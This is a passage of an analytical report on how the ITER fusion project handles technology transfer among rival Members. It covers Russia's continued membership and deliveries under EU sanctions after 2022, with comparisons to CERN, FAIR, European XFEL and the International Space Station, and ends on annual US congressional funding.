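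Software is easier to share. In late 2025 the ITER Organization published two of its main programs as open source, one for modelling plasmas and one for simulating the system that controls them. Coblentz had called the release of the modelling program "imminent" in November 2024. It took about another year, probably at least partly because every relevant owner of background rights had to agree. ITER said it could release programs straight away if it owned them completely or if their background was already public.

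Researchers from private companies can now also attend meetings of the expert groups that coordinate tokamak research among the Members. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, joined in June 2025 "on the same basis as staff from publicly funded research institutes", according to Loarte (2025), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins the ITPA*. ENN, a potential competitor from China, has also completed the formal steps to join, even though the American and Chinese governments are rivals.

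### Does ITER leak technology to rivals?

In 1983, American intelligence agencies feared that fusion exchanges would help the Soviet Union, and Ukrainian critics now claim that ITER gives Russia dual-use technology. In one sense, the project is meant to transfer technology to rivals. China and Russia each pay about a tenth of its cost and get free research licences to every invention that the other Members make under the treaty.

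But the rules do not force anyone to hand over their most sensitive knowledge. Other Members have to buy trade secrets, and governments can stop any transfer under their own export laws. In Europe, a contractor that wants to license a nuclear application outside the territory of Fusion for Energy's members must also give the agency 45 days to object, and the agency can refuse any licence it thinks conflicts with EU countries' defence interests. If the agency turned down a Chinese or Russian company for this reason, Europe would probably have to rely on the export-control exception to justify the unequal treatment.

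Some American terms are looser. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Rights in Data Special Works* (2025) gives all Members unlimited rights to use and publish the data a contractor delivers, for any purpose. In US procurement, "special works" usually means commissioned material such as reports, films and surveys, so the clause probably doesn't apply to reactor components unless an official puts it into the wrong contract.

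The lack of inspections is a more serious weakness. High-power microwave tubes, for example, have military uses. If a Member used ITER knowledge to improve one for such a use, the treaty would give the others no right to visit its laboratories. They would have to detect the misuse themselves and then prove that the knowledge came from ITER rather than from the Member's own research, which Article 20 does not restrict.

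Knowledge also spreads through people. The ITER Organization had 1,091 staff in March 2026, on contracts of up to five years, and the Members also lend it engineers. It owns what they invent while they work there, but they take their experience home. A country's factories also keep the experience they gain from making ITER parts. Where China uses its ITER experience in its own reactors, much of that experience comes from making its own parts for ITER, and no licensing rule could have prevented this.

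### Do companies hold back their best know-how?

There is better evidence for the opposite complaint, that companies keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, because the rules allow them to. A supplier can classify an old manufacturing process as a secret, sell the part, and offer the other Members only paid access to the process. American companies can get a waiver from making that offer.

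The rules also give companies a reason to call know-how old, because new know-how falls under the free research licence once it is written down. Fusion for Energy's clauses make it harder to relabel new work, but they can't cover know-how that engineers never record. Kijung Jung, as head of the Korean agency, told ITER that getting companies to share took education, training and incentives.

Fusion for Energy evidently also had trouble attracting companies. In 2013, as part of a package to win bidders, it offered contractors ownership of everything they invented, with exclusive rights outside fusion and non-exclusive rights within it (Research Professional News' *Revamped finance plan to lure businesses to Iter* (2013)). But in its contracts for technology that is not yet on the market, the agency may take over a contractor's results and let others use them if the contractor shows no interest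 in using them for four years in a row, according to Fusion for Energy's *Presentation of the model F4E pre commercial procurement contract*.

Suppliers' secrecy does little direct harm to the reactor, because the ITER Organization can use their secrets to run and repair it. It mainly harms Members that hoped to learn how to build a whole fusion plant, and private companies that may repeat mistakes ITER's suppliers have already made. It also makes the suppliers harder to replace. If Russia stopped making gyrotrons, Europe or Japan could use the inventions Russia had made for ITER but would otherwise have to rely on their own manufacturing methods.

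## How did Russia stay in after the invasion of Ukraine?

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its factories were still making parts for ITER, including a 200-tonne magnet and gyrotrons to heat the plasma. Western governments and laboratories cut most of their other research ties with Russia within months. They left it in ITER, partly because the treaty has no clause for expelling a Member. But membership did not exempt Russian parts from sanctions, and the magnet waited about half a year in St Petersburg for a ship.

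### The 2014 meeting that moved to France

Sanctions on Russia had affected ITER once before. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, US sanctions made it difficult for American delegates to travel to the ITER Council meeting planned for St Petersburg on 18 and 19 June. According to Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council*, Osamu Motojima, then ITER's director-general, wrote to Council members on 30 April that he was "very much concerned" about the political tension. He thought the project should stay neutral.

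On 15 May ITER announced that the Council would meet at the reactor site in France instead. A spokesman said all seven delegations had agreed, including the Russians, who were disappointed but accepted that they could not hold the meeting without the Americans. Russia gave up the prestige of hosting but kept its seat, so the dispute never extended to its membership.

### Other ties break in 2022

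In 2022 EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, quickly suspended all contact with representatives of Russian and Belarusian public bodies and state-owned companies, including technical experts. It also restricted access to its computers and JET's data centre for scientists based in the two countries. Russians who already worked for its 30 members or their 150 affiliated institutions could continue working there.

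EUROfusion said it was following the European Commission, which pays part of its budget and also represents Euratom on the ITER Council. The EU therefore kept Russian state institutes out of its own fusion programme while its officials continued to meet Russian officials at ITER. A physicist at a Moscow institute could lose access to JET's data and still have a right to ITER's results.

Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists called for a ban on Russia in ITER too. In mid-March Science|Business described the "deafening silence" from the project. Jan Panek of the European Commission told the European Parliament that Russia could not be expelled and that no EU sanctions applied to fusion technology. He expected any penalty within ITER to need a "very sensitive discussion" among all seven Members.

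The White House took until 11 June to announce that the United States would "wind down" research collaboration with Russia. Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics reported that the policy covered federally funded projects with Russian government institutions and people affiliated with them. It had several limits:

- Agencies could not generally start new partnerships, but they could complete projects that began before the invasion.
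- Partnerships required by binding international agreements would continue.
- Universities and other non-government organisations could decide for themselves whether to cut ties.

ITER qualified for the exemptions on two grounds, as an older project and as a treaty obligation. A White House spokesperson also pointed out that ITER had no provision for expelling a member. Soon afterwards, the science ministers of the G7, which includes the United States, Japan and the largest EU countries, promised to restrict research collaboration involving the Russian government but to remain open to working with individual scientists.

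By the summer of 2022, officials in Brussels and Washington were giving the same legal reason for keeping Russia in ITER. That reason explains why Russia remained a Member, but its parts could lawfully enter the EU, and European companies could work with Rosatom, because of how the sanctions were worded.

### What EU law bans and permits

The EU has two main sanctions laws against Russia. Regulation 269/2014 freezes the assets of listed people and organisations and forbids anyone in the EU to give them money or other resources. Regulation 833/2014 restricts trade, transport, finance and services.

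The EU's asset-freeze list is the greater danger for ITER. Grigolli and Piacentini, sanctions specialists at a Milan law firm, found in *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes* (2023) that the EU had not listed anyone for involvement in Russia's civil nuclear industry. Poland and the Baltic states wanted measures against Rosatom, starting with its top executives, and Ukraine had long asked for the same. If the EU listed Rosatom itself, European companies would have to stop dealing with it and its subsidiaries worldwide, and could hardly work with Russia's Domestic Agency for ITER, which is part of Rosatom. Rosatom's reactor projects in Hungary and Egypt gave the EU further reason to hesitate.

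Regulation 833/2014 already affects ITER in many places. Most of its relevant bans have a derogation, or written exception, for civil nuclear work. The table lists the main bans, as Grigolli and Piacentini describe them, and the ITER activities they could affect.

| Article | What it bans | Derogation for nuclear research? | What it could affect at ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2a | Exports to Russia of listed sensitive goods | Yes, with a permit | Western equipment for Russian factories |
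| 3ea | Russian-flagged ships in EU ports | No, only for nuclear fuel and goods needed to run civil nuclear facilities | Parts that travel by sea |
| 3g and 3i | Imports of listed Russian goods | Yes, with a permit | Parts arriving in France |
| 3k | Exports of listed industrial goods, such as pumps and valves | Yes, with a permit | Western equipment for Russian factories |
| 5k | Public contracts with Russian companies | Yes, with a permit | Work that European agencies buy from Russia |
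| 5l | Public support for Russian state bodies, including Euratom money | Yes, without a permit | Joint work paid for by Euratom |
| 5n | Engineering and other professional services for Russian bodies | Yes, with a permit | European engineers advising Russian suppliers |

In July 2022, Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* reported that EU sanctions explicitly exempted ITER. This is true of Article 5l, which names the ITER Agreement and exempts cooperation between governments under it. The derogations that Grigolli and Piacentini quote from the other articles do not mention ITER, but most refer to "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research and development", which fits the project well.

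The derogation from the ban on Russian-flagged ships in EU ports is narrower. It covers the transport of nuclear fuel and other goods "strictly necessary for the functioning of civil ...". ITER's magnets are not fuel and the reactor was years from functioning, so a national authority would have had trouble applying the derogation to them. But the ban covered ships, not their cargo, so a Russian magnet could still enter a French port on a vessel with another flag if the owner was willing to carry it.

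Companies had reasons to be cautious even where the law allowed their work. The regulation does not define "civil nuclear capabilities", and a permit or an interpretation from one country's authority does not bind the others. By mid-2023 the Italian authorities had not issued any permit for civil nuclear work, and it was unclear which of two bodies should handle some applications. Under Article 5l a company needs no permit, but it must judge for itself whether it qualifies, and it bears the risk of being wrong. Italy treats an intentional breach of the sanctions as a crime, and Latvia punishes even a negligent one. A shipowner or bank might well turn down lawful ITER business rather than take that risk.

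### Payments and licences

ITER's practice of accepting parts as contributions also helped it through the sanctions. Russia pays Russian factories for the parts it owes, so nobody in the West has to send Rosatom money for them. If the ITER Organization had bought a magnet from Rosatom under an ordinary contract, each payment would have had to pass through a European bank.

Russia does have to send its cash contributions abroad. By the end of 2024 it had paid nearly as much as South Korea or India, so most of the money has evidently arrived.

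A change to EU sanctions in April 2026 may complicate Russia's participation. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026), part of the 20th round of sanctions, widened the EU's ban on accepting money from Russia to cover research institutions, universities, companies and public bodies that carry out research. The stated reason is that Russian funding can lead to transfers of knowledge and access to infrastructure, and can serve influence campaigns. The new paragraph does not mention ITER, but read literally, the ban could cover the ITER Organization, a research body in France that Russia partly funds. European officials are unlikely to apply it to Russia's ITER payments, because Euratom has agreed by treaty that Russia should make them.

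The same regulation revises the limits on exports of pipes, pumps and drilling equipment, and repeats the derogation for nuclear research in them. After four years of war, the EU was still allowing for civil nuclear cooperation in new sanctions.

Russia was able to stay in ITER mainly because EU sanctions include exemptions that governments needed for their power stations and would have needed even without ITER. Several EU countries still buy Russian nuclear fuel. Harici puts these imports at 347.9 million euros for 2025, with the Netherlands and France buying more than 90 percent. The European Commission announced plans to ban Russian nuclear fuel and technology but has delayed them. France, which hosts the reactor, is among the countries with the most to lose from a stricter law.

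American sanctions affect hardware less than technical information, because the United States sends its parts to France. US export controls can also apply to what an American engineer shows a Russian colleague. The treaty's exception for national export controls would allow the Western Members to withhold drawings or equipment from Russia, and Russia to do the same to them.

### The magnet that waited for a ship

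Poloidal field coil 1 (PF1) is the top ring-shaped magnet in the set that helps shape and control the plasma. It is about nine metres wide, and Russia took more than eight years to make it. It was due to leave St Petersburg for Marseille in May 2022, but the EU had closed its ports to Russian ships in April.

In July the coil was still in Russia, and officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Leonardo Biagioni, the deputy chief financial officer of Fusion for Energy, said at a conference in Leiden that some Russian shipments were suspended "because we are not finding a way to move items". He expected the whole project to be delayed. A spokesman for ITER told Science|Business that the war had had "remarkably little effect", that workers were packing the coil, and that he foresaw no problem shipping it. Electrical equipment was still arriving from Russia by land with minor delays.

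The ship left on 1 November for a voyage of about two weeks. A Rosatom representative told AFP, in *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022), that international tensions had "practically" not affected the work, although the magnet left almost six months late. The magnet was in France by the end of 2024.

Biagioni was right about the shipment, but the spokesman was also right about the schedule, because ITER had not planned to install PF1 for several years. The wait did not hold up the assembly crews, who had more serious trouble in the same months with the faulty vessel sectors and thermal shield from South Korea. If the coil had been next in line for installation, the six-month delay would have stopped work on the reactor.

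Two weeks after the coil sailed, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, warned that Russian involvement "presents a risk of further delays and increased costs". It noted that Russia owed both parts and annual payments, according to Science|Business. Fusion for Energy replied that it understood Russia would do its utmost to deliver both, but that it could not yet quantify the effect. ITER's spokesman said land deliveries were running weeks late and Russian officials were still promising full support.

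The warning was reasonable, but Russia has not been a main cause of delay, and by the end of 2025 the project was slightly ahead of its new plan. The war raised ITER's costs by pushing up energy and material prices, but expelling Russia would not have lowered those prices.

The sanctions also affected private companies that weren't bound by a treaty. In the first weeks of the war, the sanctions disrupted deliveries from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems. But unlike ITER's Members, the company could look for another supplier without asking Russia.

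### What has come from Russia since

Russian deliveries have continued. ITER's undated *Recent milestones in Russia* lists switching equipment, conducting bars and resistors that protect the power supply of the superconducting magnets. After a final design review, the Efremov Institute in St Petersburg started serial production of further parts. It planned to send up to 15 trailers of finished equipment to France by the end of that year.

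Russia has also shipped a 20-tonne steel frame from a factory in Bryansk. It belongs to the first of three test stands for port plugs, the large blocks that will close the openings in the reactor and carry instruments and heating equipment. Engineers will heat the plugs and test them in a vacuum on these stands before installing them. About 30 plugs have to pass through the stands, so a fault or long delay in the Russian equipment could hold up parts from several other Members.

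The most difficult Russian parts are still to come. Russia and China are making 225 panels for the hottest areas of the first wall. These must withstand 4.7 megawatts of heat per square metre, more than twice the load on the 215 panels that Europe is making for the cooler areas. A full-size Russian prototype with beryllium tiles passed its factory tests, but the Efremov Institute had to start a new round of tests after the project switched to tungsten. It is also studying a boron carbide coating to keep tungsten out of the plasma.

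Russia's share also includes gyrotrons and the dome at the bottom of the reactor chamber. Russia delivered a full-size prototype of the dome in December 2021, two months before the invasion.

I have seen no sign in this record that Russia held back parts to put pressure on the West, though it used gas that way in the same year, cutting off several EU countries. The gas cut-off hurt only its customers, but stopping deliveries to ITER would also have hurt Russia, which would have lost its place in one of its last joint projects with the West. Andrey Mednikov, the Russian engineer in charge of making PF1, told AFP that "everyone would lose" if the cooperation ended.

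### Could ITER be finished without Russia?

As the PF1 coil left St Petersburg, Leonid Khimchenko, a senior scientist at the Russian ITER centre, told AFP that without it "the tokamak will not work". The design does need all six ring magnets, but another supplier could probably have made this one. Europe and China also contributed to the set, as ITER's spokesperson said in 2026, so the skills exist elsewhere. Replacing PF1 would still have taken years, and the ITER Organization or another Member would have had to pay for it.

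The other members could also replace most of what Russia still owes. Japan, Europe and India make gyrotrons too, and China makes the same type of first-wall panel. The switching equipment would be harder to replace because Russia is the only supplier, although Russia had earned most of the credit for it by the end of 2024. The others could probably finish ITER without Russia, but years later. Asking China for the remaining panels would also make the Western Members more dependent on another rival.

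The claim is weaker now than it was in 2022, because PF1 is in France and would stay there if Russia left.

Early in the war, the Western Members needed Russia's parts and had no legal way to remove it. As the parts arrive, they need Russia less but still have no legal way to remove it, so the missing expulsion clause becomes a more important reason why Russia is still a member.

### The Ukrainian criticism

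The most detailed public case against Russia's role in ITER is *The unpeaceful atom* (European Pravda, 2026) by Olena Lapenko, who works on security at DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. She calls ITER a sanctions exception that works in the aggressor's favour. She partly blames ITER's legal immunities, although these do not protect the shippers, banks and factories the project depends on. Russian institutes help to build essential parts of the reactor, which gives them access to advanced technology and materials, some with possible military uses. She doubts that nuclear cooperation with Russia can count as peaceful while it threatens to use nuclear weapons and shells Ukrainian nuclear power plants.

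She also objects that Rosatom still takes part in International Atomic Energy Agency missions that assess whether countries are ready for nuclear power. Its official role there is independent expert, but it also sells reactors, along with its own standards and loans, to countries like those it assesses. According to European Pravda, European institutions prefer not to notice this conflict of interest. This is a good argument against Rosatom's role in those missions, but it does not apply directly to ITER, where the Members agreed long ago who would supply what.

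Her point about access to technology is partly right. Russia gets free research licences and no inspectors check how it uses them, but trade secrets and export controls limit what it can obtain. Russia also contributes knowledge, since it has long experience with gyrotrons. Harici reports that, for its ITER work, Rosatom set up a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. Russia gained that capacity from ITER, though it made and paid for the superconductor itself.

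Lapenko also claims that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier since the invasion, but the figures on parts do not show this. At the end of 2024, Russia's share of the credit for parts was still below its share of construction, and it already owed the parts it has delivered since 2022.

Her strongest argument is that CERN's break with Russian state institutions shows what political will can do. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was only an observer at CERN and other countries could end its status without its consent. But she asks for less than expulsion. She wants at least an open political debate about Russia's participation, which no treaty prevents the EU from holding.

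ITER's defenders reply that the project will take decades and needs the skills and factories of all its partners. They add that its founders meant scientific cooperation to survive political change. This describes ITER's origins well, though the founders had the Cold War in mind, when the two sides were rivals but not at war in Europe. The defenders have less to say about why the EU should widen its cooperation with Russian institutes beyond what the treaty requires.

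### The position in Brussels

In May 2025, Alice Teodorescu Måwe and two other members of the European Parliament questioned Russia's role in ITER. They noted that the Commission's plan to end dependence on Russian energy was "silent on fusion energy", according to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2025), a record kept by the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that Russia could not be excluded but that its influence had been "minimised", according to a summary from the news site Euractiv carried by Ground News (2025).

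"Minimised" is optimistic, because Russia can veto the most important decisions. The word may be fairer for routine decisions, where the other Members can outvote Russia.

Relations then became closer. In June 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on exchanging scientific information, joint research and training. In July Valery Falkov, the Russian science minister, visited the site with a large delegation. Euronews reported these details on 9 September, and the Armenian site mitk.am published the report in translation. ITER's spokesperson said all the project's activities complied with the relevant legal requirements.

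Andrea Wechsler, a German member of the Parliament who had signed the 2025 question, told Euronews that Jørgensen's answer was not a convincing political strategy. She asked the Commission to explain how the new forms of cooperation fit with its policy on Russia, and she wants a full security review and a plan to avoid new technological dependence. She does not want to isolate Russian researchers or students, but she does not accept that scientists' involvement makes strategic technology politically neutral.

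Her criticism is harder to answer than a demand for expulsion, because the treaty obliges Euratom to accept Russia as a Member, take its parts and share results with it, but the treaty's published terms did not oblige ITER to sign a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. The Council needs unanimity for agreements with outside countries, but this one was with an institute in a Member country, and it is unclear how much say the Commission had.

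EU governments seem to prefer not to discuss the matter. A Council of the EU document of 9 July, seen by Euronews, assessed nuclear energy and ITER without mentioning Russia and called for continued cooperation with the ITER Organization and its partners. Jørgensen visited the reactor on 7 September and, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*, said he wanted the EU to be the first in the world to commercialise fusion. The Commission was then working on a fusion strategy, already a year late. Euronews asked whether disagreement over Russia had contributed to the delay but had no answer by the time it published.

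Sehila Gonzalez de Vicente of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, expects future fusion cooperation to be mostly among trusted allies, as countries and companies try to protect valuable technology. That may be true of new projects, but the strategy the Commission has since published keeps ITER's 2034 date for the start of research. That schedule depends on Russian first-wall panels, gyrotrons and test equipment arriving on time.

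ITER also relies increasingly on Russian staff. In November 2026 a Rosatom institute announced its contract to commission Russian equipment on the site until 2031. If the ITER Organization pays for this work out of its common budget, European and American money will go to Rosatom, which ITER had largely avoided by having members contribute parts instead of money. Once the remaining parts have arrived, the project will need Russia's factories much less, but it may still need the Russian engineers who know how to run the equipment.

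## How did other international projects treat Russia after 2022?

ITER was one of many scientific projects with Russian partners when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. By June 2022 Science|Business found a "patchwork" of responses across Europe, from business as usual to full expulsion. Four other projects are useful comparisons because Russia's legal rights and contribution differed in each.

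### CERN

Russia was not one of the 23 member states that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had in 2022. It had observer status at the CERN Council and took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. The two sides signed the first agreement in 1993 and its successor in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*.

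Russian institutes had supplied CERN with people and hardware for decades. One of its large detectors contains brass from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion. Russia had also planned to contribute parts worth 50 million Swiss francs for upgrades, and 2.3 million francs a year towards running the experiments.

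CERN's member states could end the relationship without Russia's consent. The agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023).

CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In June it said it intended to end its cooperation agreements when they expired, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024. By then fewer than 350 CERN scientists still belonged to Russian institutes, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). About 90 others had found posts at European or American institutes and could stay, because the break applied to institutes, not to Russian citizens.

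One surviving link was with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries. Its separate agreement with CERN was still active at the end of 2024. Several hundred of the original 1,000 scientists belonged to the institute. In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended the institute's observer status and ruled out new joint work, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine*. Existing projects continue, but only with scientists who were already involved.

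Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that Russia provides nearly 80 percent of the Dubna institute's budget and 93 percent of its employees, and that the institute works with at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes. DiXi Group wants CERN to exclude the Dubna institute's scientists too, and Ukraine sanctioned the institute itself in August 2025. Hannes Jung, a retired German particle physicist, wants CERN to keep its link with the institute as a channel of communication. The institute is Russian in most practical respects, so its legal status as an international organisation is probably the main reason CERN treated it more gently than Russian universities.

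### FAIR

FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, is a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, Germany. Russia signed its founding convention in October 2010, and Rosatom holds the Russian shares in the German company building it. Cramer reports in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that Russia agreed to pay 17.3 percent of the construction cost, or 178 million euros. Russian factories were also making components for the accelerator and its experiments.

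FAIR's partners asked lawyers whether they could remove Russia. According to FAIR, independent lawyers currently see no grounds for doing so under international or company law.

On 17 March 2022, FAIR's other European shareholders froze all current and planned activities with Russia (FAIR, 2022). The project cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under the EU's sanctions and is reordering the parts, mainly in Europe. It says other suppliers can make everything it needs.

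Rosatom is therefore a shareholder in a project that no longer buys anything from Russia, and this has caused trouble with money. Russia has continued to pay, except in 2022, but less than its share of the yearly cash bill, according to FAIR's *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*, the company's annual accounts. FAIR also cannot use some of the Russian money in its budget for commissioning, the work of testing and starting up the machine:

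| Commissioning budget | Approved (million euros) | Available without the blocked Russian money (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| 2026 | 93.85 | 77.57 |

In both periods the missing money is 17.3 percent of the budget, the share Russia accepted in 2010. The accounts do not show who blocked the money. Managers have had to put the most important commissioning work first. In 2025 they talked to Rosatom about how it would meet its earlier commitments and whether it would help pay for operation, but they reached no agreement.

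The shortfall is awkward for FAIR but does not threaten the project, because Germany has provided about 81 percent of the cash for construction. At the end of 2025 the accelerator was 68 percent complete against a planned 88 percent. According to the accounts, the delay is mainly due to slow manufacturing in the partner countries and at some suppliers. Replacing the Russian parts may have contributed, but the accounts do not list it as a cause. In July 2025 the FAIR Council extended the convention by ten years, according to GSI's *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025). This presumably extends Russia's membership too.

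### The European X-ray laser

Russia joined the European XFEL, an X-ray research laser near Hamburg, through a 2009 convention. The Kurchatov Institute, which holds Russia's shares, still appeared among the owners in the company's accounts for 2023, *Jahressabschluss EuXFEL 2023*.

Russia's main contribution to the laser was money. Cramer puts it at 23.1 percent of the construction cost, about 250 million euros, which made Russia the second-largest funder and filled a gap that Spain and Italy had left after the 2008 financial crisis. T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* gives a figure of 27 percent from Bernd Ebeling, a spokesman for the laser, based on Russia's shareholding. The laser was finished by 2022, so the other shareholders were not waiting for Russian parts.

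Nobody seems to have found a quick way to remove Russia from this project either. On 2 March 2022 the managing directors announced that they would suspend existing agreements with Russian institutions and sign no new ones, "while respecting the mandatory legal obligations". In June a spokesman told Science|Business that there was no decision yet on Russia's status. Scientists at Russian institutes can no longer take part in experiments, though Russians who work elsewhere can.

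Excluding Russian institutes has also reduced what Russia owes. Since 2024 each shareholder's contribution to running costs has depended partly on how much its scientists use the laser. Russian institutes cannot use it, so Russia's share fell to about 17 percent, according to Ebeling. The laser costs about 120 million euros a year to run, so a drop from 27 percent would leave the other shareholders paying about 12 million euros more a year.

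The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, another X-ray source, responded similarly. Russia, which pays 6 percent of the facility's budget, declined to attend an extraordinary meeting in March 2022 at which the rest of the council condemned the invasion (ESRF, 2022). In June Russia was still a member, but collaboration had stopped.

### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit with a permanent crew. Russia is a full partner under a 1998 agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and eleven European countries.

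Russia built and runs one of the International Space Station's two main segments. Atmospheric drag constantly lowers the station, and in 2022 Russian engines and cargo ships provided most of the thrust to raise it again. The American segment supplies much of the electricity that the Russian one uses and has the gyroscopes that normally keep the station steady. Neither side could have run its segment alone for long without new equipment.

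The 1998 agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner, although any partner can leave on a year's notice.

In March 2022 CERN Courier called Russia's future cooperation on the International Space Station uncertain. In July Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave after 2024. But the same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in the autumn an American flew on a Russian spacecraft and a Russian on an American one. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had agreed to stay until 2028, while the other partners planned to continue until 2030.

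NASA has also prepared to manage without Russian engines, and like ITER it needs Russia less each year. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down at the end of its life, a job it had earlier planned to give to Russian cargo ships.

### Five projects side by side

| Project | Russia's legal position | What the others needed from Russia in 2022 | Could they remove it? | What happened |
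|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Member by treaty | A magnet, switching equipment, gyrotrons, wall panels | Only if all six agreed after a serious breach of the treaty | Still a Member and still delivering parts |
| Space station | Partner by treaty | Engines and cargo ships that keep the station up | No procedure for it | Still a partner, with a commitment until 2028 |
| FAIR | Party to a convention, and shareholder | Components that other suppliers could make | Lawyers found no grounds | Still a shareholder, but cooperation frozen |
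| European XFEL | Party to a convention, and shareholder | A share of the running costs | No decision by June 2022 | Still a shareholder in 2023, but its institutes shut out |
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | Upgrade parts and a small annual payment | Yes, by giving notice | Out since November 2024, except through Dubna |

Treaty status explains quite well whether Russia still formally belongs to a project. Russia joined four of the five projects through treaties between governments, and none of the four has removed it. The exception is CERN, where Russia's participation depended on an agreement that CERN could decline to renew. CERN did decline, but it let the agreement run to its last day, two and a half years after its Council had declared its intention to end it.

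A project's treaty status does not explain whether Russia still takes part. FAIR and the X-ray laser had much the same legal problem as ITER, but they stopped working with Russian institutes within weeks. ITER's critics would do better to cite FAIR than CERN. European Pravda concedes that CERN is not a legal analogue of ITER, but FAIR is a fairly close one, and its partners froze cooperation with Russia even though they could not expel it. DiXi Group recommends a mechanism for replacing Russia in contracts and project components, which is roughly what FAIR did with its suppliers.

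The differences between the five cases fit better with how easily partners could replace Russia's contribution than with whether they physically depended on it. ITER and the space station cannot work without parts that Russia was responsible for, but an accelerator cannot work with missing components either. FAIR could cancel its Russian orders because other suppliers were able to make the same things. The space station's partners could not replace the Russian engines quickly, and there was a crew on board. ITER was in between, since the other Members could have replaced most of the Russian parts, but only after years of delay.

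The European Space Agency ended its cooperation with Russia on the ExoMars rover even though it had no substitute for the Russian rocket and landing platform. The rover was due to leave for Mars in September 2022, and its launch has slipped to 2028. A rover can stay in storage for six years, but a space station cannot go that long without its engines, and a stalled ITER would still have to pay much of its staff. So the harm done by waiting for a substitute may matter more than whether one exists at the time. ExoMars also rested on an agreement between two space agencies rather than a treaty between governments, so its weaker legal basis could explain the break equally well.

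Who makes the decisions probably mattered too. India is a shareholder in FAIR, but the European shareholders announced the freeze without India. They could do this because the site is in Germany and Germany pays most of the cost. At ITER, Europe shares the Council with China and India and had no contracts with the Russian factories to cancel. Decision-making power cannot explain every case, because all of Russia's partners on the space station had imposed sanctions on it and still kept it in the project.

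The EU's sanctions exemption for ITER also covers cooperation between governments on space programmes, and these are the two areas where Russia is still a working partner. This doesn't settle why those partnerships lasted, since EU governments wrote the exemptions, presumably because they already wanted to keep the projects going.

### What so few cases cannot settle

Five projects are too few to separate such overlapping explanations. Russia kept both its membership and its working role only in ITER and the space station, where it had a treaty and was also hard to replace, but two cases could easily agree by chance. The two projects that kept Russia as a shareholder but stopped working with it are both in Germany, so German policy might explain both. A treaty-based project in France or Japan, with Russian parts that were easy to replace, would be a better test of whether ITER's treaty or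 its reliance on Russian hardware mattered more.

All five projects were also running or well under way by 2022. The sample therefore leaves out joint projects that collapsed earlier and those that governments never started because they did not trust each other. INTOR, the joint study of the 1970s and 1980s, never led to a reactor, and many other proposals must have ended sooner and left less of a record. Leaving these out makes cooperation between rivals look more durable than it is. The five cases offer some evidence about what keeps a partner in an existing project, but very little about how likely rivals are to start one.

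Russia was also never the largest contributor to any of these projects. Its share of construction ranged from 9 percent at ITER to 23 or 27 percent at the X-ray laser, and none of the research sites was on its territory. The other members could hardly have excluded a host or largest contributor and carried on. The dispute was also about a war, and a dispute about the technology the partners were developing together would put much more strain on a joint project.

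Some of these outcomes may not last. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, supports the break with Russia but told Physics Today that relations will resume when the war ends. American and Soviet fusion exchanges resumed after the break over Afghanistan. CERN would need a new agreement with Russia to resume cooperation, while FAIR and the X-ray laser could probably restart more quickly because Russia never formally left them.

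## How have the United States and China stayed in while competing over fusion?

Unlike the quarrel with Russia, which is about a war, the rivalry between the United States and China is over fusion itself. Each country is building its own machines and hopes to sell the first power plants, but both are still Members of ITER. China has mostly delivered what it owes without much public dispute. The United States has been less predictable because Congress must vote on its contribution every year.

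### A promise that Congress renews every year

The United States joined ITER by a "congressional-executive agreement", according to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, while the other six Members joined by treaty. Both houses of Congress approved the agreement in an ordinary law, the Energy Policy Act of 2005, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The agreement is as binding internationally as a treaty. Under either, the government can spend only what Congress appropriates, usually for one year at a time.

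Each year the White House proposes a sum for ITER. Committees in the House and the Senate write their own figures into the bill that funds the Energy Department, and the two chambers then agree on a final amount. The department uses the money to pay American manufacturers and to send cash to the project in France. No step requires the total to match what the United States owes.

In the 2010s, total US funding for ITER often fell short. The Senate's appropriators included nothing for ITER in their bills for 2016, 2017 and 2018. The House included money each time, and the final budgets provided 115, 50 and 122 million dollars. The 2017 money was only for parts, so the United States fell behind on its cash contributions.

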